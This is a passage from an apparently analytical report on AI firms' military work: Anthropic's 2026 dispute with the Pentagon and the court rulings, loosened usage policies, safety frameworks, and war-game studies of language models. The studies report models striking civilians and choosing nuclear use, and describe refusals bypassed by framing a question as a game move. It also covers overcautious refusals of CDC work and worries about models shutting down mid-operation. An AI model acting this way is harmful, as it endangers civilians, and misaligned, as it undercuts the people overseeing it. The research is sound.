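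Suppose an intelligence unit loads a year of purchased phone location records for an American city into a system that runs on Claude, and asks which phones were near a series of protests. Anthropic's policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and that limit holds if the model refuses because of its training. If the model answers, the monitor records a risk score that Anthropic never sees. If a newspaper reports the search eight months later, Anthropic can complain to its partner and withhold the next model, but the unit already has its list of phones and can keep using its current model.

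### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had far more control over a military customer in 2025, because that customer was using its commercial cloud. Reports appeared on August 6 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Citing its privacy commitments to customers, the company searched its own business records rather than the unit's files. It found support for parts of the reports, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

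On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The decision came seven weeks after the article. By then the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data center, according to the Guardian, whose sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft enforced its terms but probably did not stop the surveillance.

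Anthropic could not have done the same, because it hands over a model that others run, while Microsoft held the customer's accounts and could see roughly what the customer was using. On a classified network, the cloud company that operates the servers is better placed to cut off service than the developer is. A contract can also prevent a company from cutting off service, as Project Nimbus reportedly does for Google and Amazon in Israel. Microsoft was also dealing with a foreign government that had little power over an American company.

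### The threat to compel supply

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions, one of two threats he made to Amodei that day. This Korean War-era law lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other orders.

The act's reach is uncertain. Its regulations let a supplier turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, but whether a usage policy counts as such a term is untested. The government would have had a better case for demanding a copy of the existing Claude Gov than for making Anthropic train a new model that refused less. A compelled order for the existing model might still have removed the limits on its use, since they existed only in the contract.

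Hegseth chose the other threat. On February 27, a little over an hour before Anthropic's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Although Anthropic had offered to help with the change, he warned that if it was not helpful during that period, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences.

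Hegseth posted his own order about an hour later. He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have forced Amazon, which hosts Claude and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, to choose between Anthropic and the military.

### Two laws and two courts

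The formal documents followed on March 3. The department relied on two statutes (Mayer Brown, 2026). The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or command. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared attacks through the global technology supply chain. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power over information technology more broadly.

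Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both cases on March 9. No American company had publicly received such a designation before, according to CGTN (2026).

The government's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator with Anthropic, wrote on March 2. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its lines, and that the department would then be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also complained that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations, had used the negotiations for publicity, and had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation.

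### The ruling in California

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. Her injunction did not require the department to keep using Claude. On August 27 she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

Lin began with the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or undermine it in some other way. She read this as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. She reasoned that if a supplier became an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the secretary could apply the label to almost anyone.

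She then found that the evidence did not support Michael's main fear. According to Anthropic's undisputed account of how Claude works on military networks, the company could not interfere with a model in use. In a March 17 declaration, Michael had repeated the warning about a shutdown during an operation, but the declaration he filed a week later discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version and tests it first. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case depended on its distrust of Anthropic.

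The department had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that anyone had considered them. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

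On its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Lin pointed to Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and to Michael's complaint about the company's hostility in the press. The government replied that a quiet refusal would have created the same risk.

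The timing makes the security rationale for the designation hard to believe. The department had worked with the restrictions for about two years without raising a security concern, and Hegseth first mentioned a designation after the dispute had become public. On March 4, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". A signed contract would have settled the dispute over permitted uses but would not have prevented sabotage. The government's own lawyers said they feared hidden changes to the model regardless of the department's contractual rights.

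Lin also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. She relied partly on a ruling the Washington appeals court had issued nine days earlier for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

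Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, concedes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else. It does not justify Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic, and the government admitted that no statute authorized the ban.

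### The ruling in Washington

In the Washington case, by contrast, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department buys AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the order and said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

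The panel wrote that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", and it asked both sides whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Lin thought the government's case was weakest on that factual point.

At the hearing on May 19, Katsas and Rao seemed less interested in sabotage than in unpredictability. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Both suggested that this, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could be enough to justify the label. Lin reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if every leading model is opaque, opacity is no reason to single out Anthropic.

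On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to allow certain uses, and rejected the claim that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

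The 2018 law gives the government more latitude. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A supplier that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks is arguably manipulating how the model works, even if the motive is good and the limit is well known. The law also lets an agency head act before giving notice when there is an urgent national security need, and the majority accepted that the department had lawfully acted on that ground.

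Critics think the majority stretched the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply chain risk, which leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in court, and its members have an interest in a narrow definition.

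Katsas's worry about a sudden shutdown is serious, but it applies more to some other suppliers than to Anthropic. A model might refuse a task halfway through because of its training, and testing may miss a refusal that appears only in rare conditions. But Anthropic has no way to interrupt a model in use, while OpenAI's filters can stop a request. The department accepted those filters from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes". This suggests officials cared more about a supplier's willingness to accept their authority than about its technical power to interrupt them.

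Henderson, who had criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but that would support the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Such rehearings are rare because most of the court's active judges have to vote for one. But Samuel Morse expects one because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. His article, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), appeared on November 20, while the petition was pending. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, although the split between the two courts gives the judges another reason to rehear the case.

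### What the rulings left in force

The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different statutes and Lin's also covered the much broader orders of February 27. As of late November 2026 the government's measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The president's order | Every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled for Anthropic against most of the agencies that acted on it |
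| Hegseth's ban on dealings | Military contractors could do no business at all with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government did not defend it on the merits |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Vacated on August 27 |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including those that contractors supply | Upheld on September 25; rehearing petition pending |

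Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have restored the two restrictions on military use. Lin protected the company from punishment for refusing, but the department could still switch to a supplier that accepted its terms. Under the Washington ruling, a supplier that refuses can lose both the contract in dispute and work as another company's subcontractor. A smaller company that depended on defense customers would probably give in sooner than Anthropic.

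That ruling could also discourage companies from building limits into their models. Building a prohibition into the model is a more effective safeguard than only writing it into the contract, but it gives officials a better argument that the product may fail them. A company that relies on the contract alone can say that the military's systems will keep running whatever happens.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

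Anthropic told the California court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray".

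How much Anthropic actually lost is less clear. Its estimate assumed that every measure would stay in force, but Lin's injunction stopped the broadest ones within a month. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters. The government pointed to news reports that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because the injunction was protecting Anthropic by then. That reasoning is fair when assessing the threatened harm, but the injunction also means that nobody has seen what the full set of measures would have done.

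Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the exclusion. The company first sold shares to the public on November 19, less than two months after losing in Washington, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Most of Anthropic's customers have no connection to the Pentagon, so the company could withstand the loss.

Contractors have been more cautious. After the September ruling, Blank Rome lawyers suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The ruling doesn't require this. But an engineering firm that uses Claude for commercial clients and another model for the Pentagon has to keep the two apart and be able to prove it, and some firms will find it simpler to drop Claude. Anthropic may therefore lose customers in markets that the exclusion does not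 legally cover.

### Pressure outside the contract

The government still wanted Anthropic's best technology while it fought the company in court. In April Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, soon began deploying it, as did NASA. Amodei discussed further cooperation with White House officials on April 17. A company with a model that the government badly wants has some bargaining power, whatever its contracts say, but only until competitors have something similar.

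On June 12 the government used a different power, export controls. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department's order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and the publicly sold Fable 5. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the first use of export controls on an AI model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a company with foreign users and engineers may have to shut a model down for everyone to comply quickly.

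The post attributes the order to a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic said that a competing model, GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the order singled out one company for a weakness others shared, but that does not establish a motive. The post is sympathetic to Anthropic and leaves open whether officials acted from ignorance or malice. No public evidence connects the order to the dispute over military use.

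A company deciding whether to insist on its terms has to consider such powers even if officials never mention them in negotiations. The Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic from selling its strongest models to anyone for nearly three weeks, until July 1, while the defense agreement at the center of its dispute with the Pentagon had been worth at most $200 million over two years.

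## Whether defense work weakens safety commitments

A company can also loosen its own promises without a court fight. AI developers set rules on what customers may not do with a model, promise to test it for dangerous abilities before release, and train it to behave in certain ways, including when to refuse. Defense work has clearly loosened the rules on use, but its effect on testing and model behavior is harder to establish.

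### Rules on use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy still banned developing or using weapons but no longer banned military use, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI said it wanted to make the page clearer. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, later said the company also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update gave it "the ability to have these discussions". Felix's statement suggests that defense work was one reason for the change.

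Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording put legality ahead of safety, since much of what armies do is lawful. OpenAI's 2026 agreement for classified networks, which takes "all lawful purposes" as its starting point, went further. The old ban on military use may have had little effect, though. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

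Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons and other technologies mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that broke international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced that list with three general aims. It now promises to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, cites global competition over AI and calls for AI that "supports national security". When AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred the agency to a post that didn't mention them, according to Fortune (2025).

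Under the new principles, Google is also supposed to consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on general-purpose technology that is already widely available. A year later the company left the Pentagon's drone swarm competition but licensed its general-purpose models for any lawful government purpose. The distinction is reasonable for email but less convincing for a model that can rank targets without any custom work.

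Anthropic kept its public rules and wrote exceptions for governments. In June 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as exposing sabotage campaigns or warning of military activity. The agencies still could not use Claude for designing or using weapons or for malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in Anthropic's safety policy for models that do not need the strictest safeguards.

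Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page, lists what the company considers before it grants an exception, including the agency's legal powers, the independent and democratic oversight it faces, and its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic. In December 2025 the page still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations. A reader of the help page would not have guessed that the military could use Claude for such operations, though Anthropic might say that an attack ordered by a lawful government is not "malicious".

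OpenAI and Google changed their rules for every customer, while Anthropic made exceptions that the public cannot use. Anthropic's approach leaves its general rules intact, but it puts the rules that matter most in contracts that outsiders cannot read.

### Tests before release

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI. The frameworks have shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union.

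AI companies' safety frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. A model could pass every test for these risks and still mistake a bus for a missile launcher. So even a framework that covered every military deployment would leave out many of the errors that matter in an air campaign.

It is unclear how the four companies apply their frameworks on classified networks, partly because developers often rely on filters to make a capable model safe enough to release, and those filters can differ on a military network. Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything. On the day it dropped the weapons pledge, Google added a procedure to its framework for preventing misuse of a model's most dangerous abilities, but it has also agreed to help adjust its filters at the government's request. If a commercial model passes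 a safety review because of its filters, that result does not automatically apply to the military version.

A developer could reply that filters matter less there because its users are vetted analysts rather than anonymous members of the public. Vetting helps with the risk that a terrorist will misuse the model, but it does not address another risk in Google's updated framework, that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control. To catch that, someone has to watch what the model does.

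Outside evaluators can test commercial models more easily than military ones. The UK's AI safety institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, provides for published risk reports, external review of those reports, and redactions. To examine Claude Gov in use, a reviewer would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission, which Anthropic cannot grant. OpenAI's agreement provides for cleared safety researchers, but they are OpenAI employees. There is no public sign that an independent evaluator has tested any of the four companies' models as the military runs them.

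According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers.

### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise during its dispute with the Pentagon. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company was supposed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum.

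The public reasons for the new policy concern competitors. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the policy allowed more flexible responses than binding the company in advance would.

The date is the only evidence that the Pentagon caused the change. Version 3.0 introduced a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and a system of external review, which Anthropic could hardly have drafted in response to an ultimatum it received the same day. The change also didn't give Hegseth what he wanted, which was permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose. To please him, Anthropic would have had to give up its limits on surveillance and weapons, which it publicly refused to do two days later.

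The two events may still be loosely connected. Both sides had been negotiating since September, and Hegseth wanted new models within 30 days of their public release. A developer that had paused could not have met that demand, but nobody has produced a document or statement showing that this influenced Anthropic. Competition explains both events better. Hegseth could threaten to replace Anthropic because rivals would accept his terms, and Anthropic thought pausing was pointless since its rivals would keep going.

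### Models made for government

Developers usually train a language model first on a vast amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then on examples and feedback that shape how it responds, including what it refuses. A developer can repeat the later training with different examples to produce a model for government users that has much the same knowledge but behaves differently.

If a developer releases a model for others to modify, another company can do the later training. For example, the data company Scale AI tuned Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which helps with strategic planning and analysis of adversaries (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). Such tuning can change the behavior that the original developer's safety training produced.

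In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access" models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. As Abiri points out, the company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

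Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military's version of Claude. Anthropic's remark is also consistent with a model that receives much of the same training but doesn't follow the whole document. Still, he is right that outsiders cannot assume the constitution applies. The example of the soldier matters here because an army is one of the few customers that could order anyone to fire on protesters.

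The government has the opposite complaint, that safety commitments weaken defense work. Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model" through its constitution and could leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armor, according to BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*. His worry makes more sense for contractors who use the commercial Claude to design equipment than for units that use Claude Gov. The remarks BroBible quoted include no example of a faulty product.

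In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This is the best-documented case of a model's behavior causing conflict with a government customer, and government lawyers later cited it repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency disliked the solution.

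The court's order does not specify what the staff had asked. Safeguards against biological weapons could easily get in the way of ordinary disease research, because a scientist and a terrorist can ask much the same question about how a virus spreads. Letting the CDC ask such questions is sensible, but a government user can make the same argument against nearly any refusal, because each agency has a mission and expertise that the public lacks. Deciding which refusals should remain is difficult, and for Claude Gov, Anthropic and its customer decide that without public review.

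### Language models in war games

Recent experiments have tested how commercial models make military decisions. They show whether ordinary safety training holds up in a war, but they cannot show that defense contracts changed any model's conduct, because none used a model built for a military.

Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in a simulated air conflict. In each run, a single model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. A country could choose up to three of 30 actions per turn, from diplomatic messages to strikes on military bases, power stations or hospitals. Each model played 30 runs, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

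Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini. Llama hit at least one civilian target in two thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. Six countries could each take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions per run, so even Llama attacked civilians in only about one in seventy possible actions. But a single approved strike on a refugee camp is grave, and a system that makes thousands of suggestions will make even rare errors many times.

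Drinkall also gave each civilian or mixed-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. A bridge counted as 5 and a residential city as 221. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, a trend that tests that use one question at a time would miss.

Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and there were no human players for comparison. The gap in civilian strikes between Gemini and Llama was statistically significant, but with only 30 runs per model, GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

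*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a war game in which newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

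Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation randomly escalated its already extreme choices to imitate accidents. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold only 17 percent of the time without a deadline, but every time with one. An evaluator who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called the model cautious, even too passive. The number of games is small, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But real crises have deadlines, and a safety test without one could fail to show how a model behaves under pressure.

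*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied the language of the prompt. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. Alpha had nuclear weapons ready to launch, and its rival, Beta, had none and could not retaliate. Launching always won the game. In the three scenarios, Alpha was losing, level or far ahead, and when it was far ahead it would win without launching. The prompt didn't mention ethics or civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

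| Model | Launches when losing, English | Launches when level, English | Launches when far ahead, English | Launches when far ahead, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
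| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, to test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered more. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when it was far ahead and reasoning in English, but in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. A joint American and Japanese headquarters could therefore get different advice on the same question, depending on the language the software reasoned in.

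A high launch rate in this game doesn't mean that a model would recommend a real nuclear strike. Many people would also launch in a board game that rewards it, and Touchent did not test any. Touchent used a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike but answer when the question is a move in a game. That weakens refusal as a safeguard for military planning, where war games are routine. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft for Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into planning and war games for its Indo-Pacific and European commands, with people overseeing the results.

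There is limited evidence on how language models compare with people in a crisis. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whose work Payne discusses, gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive. A military that takes the models' advice would need staff who expect that bias and have time to correct it.

### Whether military customers demand safer models

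Defense work could also make AI safer. An officer has good reason to reject a model that invents coordinates, since the mistake could kill friendly troops or civilians. Military buyers can afford tests that a small business cannot. The government vetted Anthropic for a security clearance, and in June 2025 it authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified data. The department's comparisons of AI answers with human ones are probably more testing than most companies do before they buy a chatbot.

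Vetting and data authorizations, however, protect secrets and do little to show whether a model gives good advice. The department's own tests come closer to measuring that, but the department decides what counts as a good answer. Military testers usually count a refusal as a failure. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", though the final contract did not include the phrase. Defense customers may therefore get models that make fewer mistakes and refuse less often, but refusing less is an improvement only when the orders are good.

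Better testing may also not be enough for some uses. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in a December 2025 paper that government agencies should ban generative AI that would "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", according to Newsday. She thinks language models make too many errors to be used where lives are at risk. Her proposed ban would go further than Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, and depending on what "guide" means, it could cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

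The department has an incentive to test, but it also wants to move quickly, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute.

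## Whether state ownership changes who is responsible

Most of the law on attack applies regardless of who owns a data center, and responsibility depends less on ownership than on who gave the orders. However, a government that owned its AI infrastructure would not have to negotiate terms with a cloud company, and it could keep its own work out of buildings that banks and hospitals use.

### Three ways to run a military data center

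South Korea's defense ministry runs its own data center, the Defense Integrated Data Center, which holds information from the army, navy and air force. Since 2023 the center has also hosted a platform for developing military AI. According to the ZDNet Korea article *국방 AI, 군사비밀 데이터까지 활용…전군 플랫폼 새로 짠다* (이, 2026), the platform can use only ordinary data because it does not meet the security rules for secret material. Most data from weapons and command systems is secret. The ministry plans to bring the platform up to those rules by 2027 with a 21.4 billion won upgrade (about $15 million), which includes 16 advanced AI chips.

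The ministry still depends on companies. A private consortium led by the telephone company KT won the contract to rebuild the center, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Replacement of Aging Equipment and Intelligent SW-Centered Operation*. ETNews' *Changing old system to ‘Cloud Environment’* reports a budget of about 166 billion won.

In 2016 hackers, presumably North Korean, got into the center through one of its suppliers, the company that made the military's antivirus software. They used what they stole from the company to enter a ministry server, then spread malware through a point where the internal network was connected to the internet (Choi, *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*). A lawmaker said they stole 235 gigabytes of documents, including the South Korean and American plan for all-out war with the North (Korea JoongAng Daily, *North Korea stole classified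 data*). The government sued the antivirus supplier and the network contractor for 5 billion won, but a Seoul court rejected the claim.

The US Energy Department owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and contractors run them. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos laboratory. The government owns the machine, a contractor operates it, and OpenAI trained the model. The Pentagon's proposed "AI Arsenal" would use much the same arrangement for military data centers.

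Some projects fall between these arrangements and an ordinary commercial cloud. Hanwha Aerospace, a South Korean arms maker, is building its own data center for military AI in Changwon and plans to start service in July 2028, according to *병력 감소에 커지는 AI 역할…한화, 국방 데이터센터 구축* (류, 2026). The center will be privately owned but won't have the civilian customers that make an ordinary cloud so risky to attack.

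| | Run by the ministry | Government site run by a contractor | Commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | The state | The state | The company |
| Who can cut the military off? | The ministry itself | The government, though the contractor's staff could walk out | The company, unless its contract forbids it |
| When do the operators' acts count as the state's? | Whenever they act in their official role | When they use delegated public authority or follow the state's instructions | Under the same rules as for a contractor, though the state gives fewer instructions |
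| Who else loses service in an attack? | Usually few civilians | Usually few civilians | Possibly banks, hospitals and thousands of companies |

### What ownership leaves unchanged

Whether a building may lawfully be attacked depends on what it does for the enemy's forces, not on who owns it. If the two Koreas went back to war, a ministry data center that held current war plans would be a lawful target, and so would a Hanwha data center that ran the army's targeting software. A state-owned data center that handled only school records would be a civilian object. A civilian technician at the ministry also has the same protection as one at Amazon.

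Ownership does matter if an enemy captures the building instead of bombing it. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupying army may take the state's movable property if it is useful for military operations. It may also seize privately owned communications equipment, but must return it and settle compensation when peace comes. Servers plausibly count as communications equipment, in which case Amazon could reclaim its machines after a war but the Korean ministry could not.

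### When a company's acts count as the state's

A state is responsible for a breach of international law only if the act was its own. The usual guide is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly apply them.

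Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official role is an act of the state. Soldiers and ministry staff are organs, so if an officer approves an unlawful strike, the state is responsible no matter which company's software proposed the target. Article 5 extends this to people and companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as private guards who hold prisoners. Article 8 covers anyone who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

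Suppose enemy hackers break into a cloud company, and one of its engineers wipes the server they used, which also ran a hospital's systems in another country. If she did it on her own initiative, her government did not commit the act. If the defense ministry told the company to wipe the server, the act was the state's under Article 8. If a statute licensed companies to strike back at hackers on the state's behalf, Article 5 would probably apply, and the state would be responsible even if she exceeded the license. The government could also make the act its own afterwards by formally adopting it, but praising her would not be enough.

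State ownership of all the company's shares does not by itself change these answers, because the commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. But ownership makes it easier for officials to give instructions, and if they use the state's shares to bring about a particular result, the state is responsible for that result.

It is hard to prove that a state controls a private group closely enough to be responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court still did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that it effectively controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. A cloud contract gives a military much less control over its supplier than the United States had over the contras. The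 supplier is therefore usually responsible for wrongs it commits independently, while the military is responsible for what it does with the supplier's tools.

### State-linked companies in China and the Gulf

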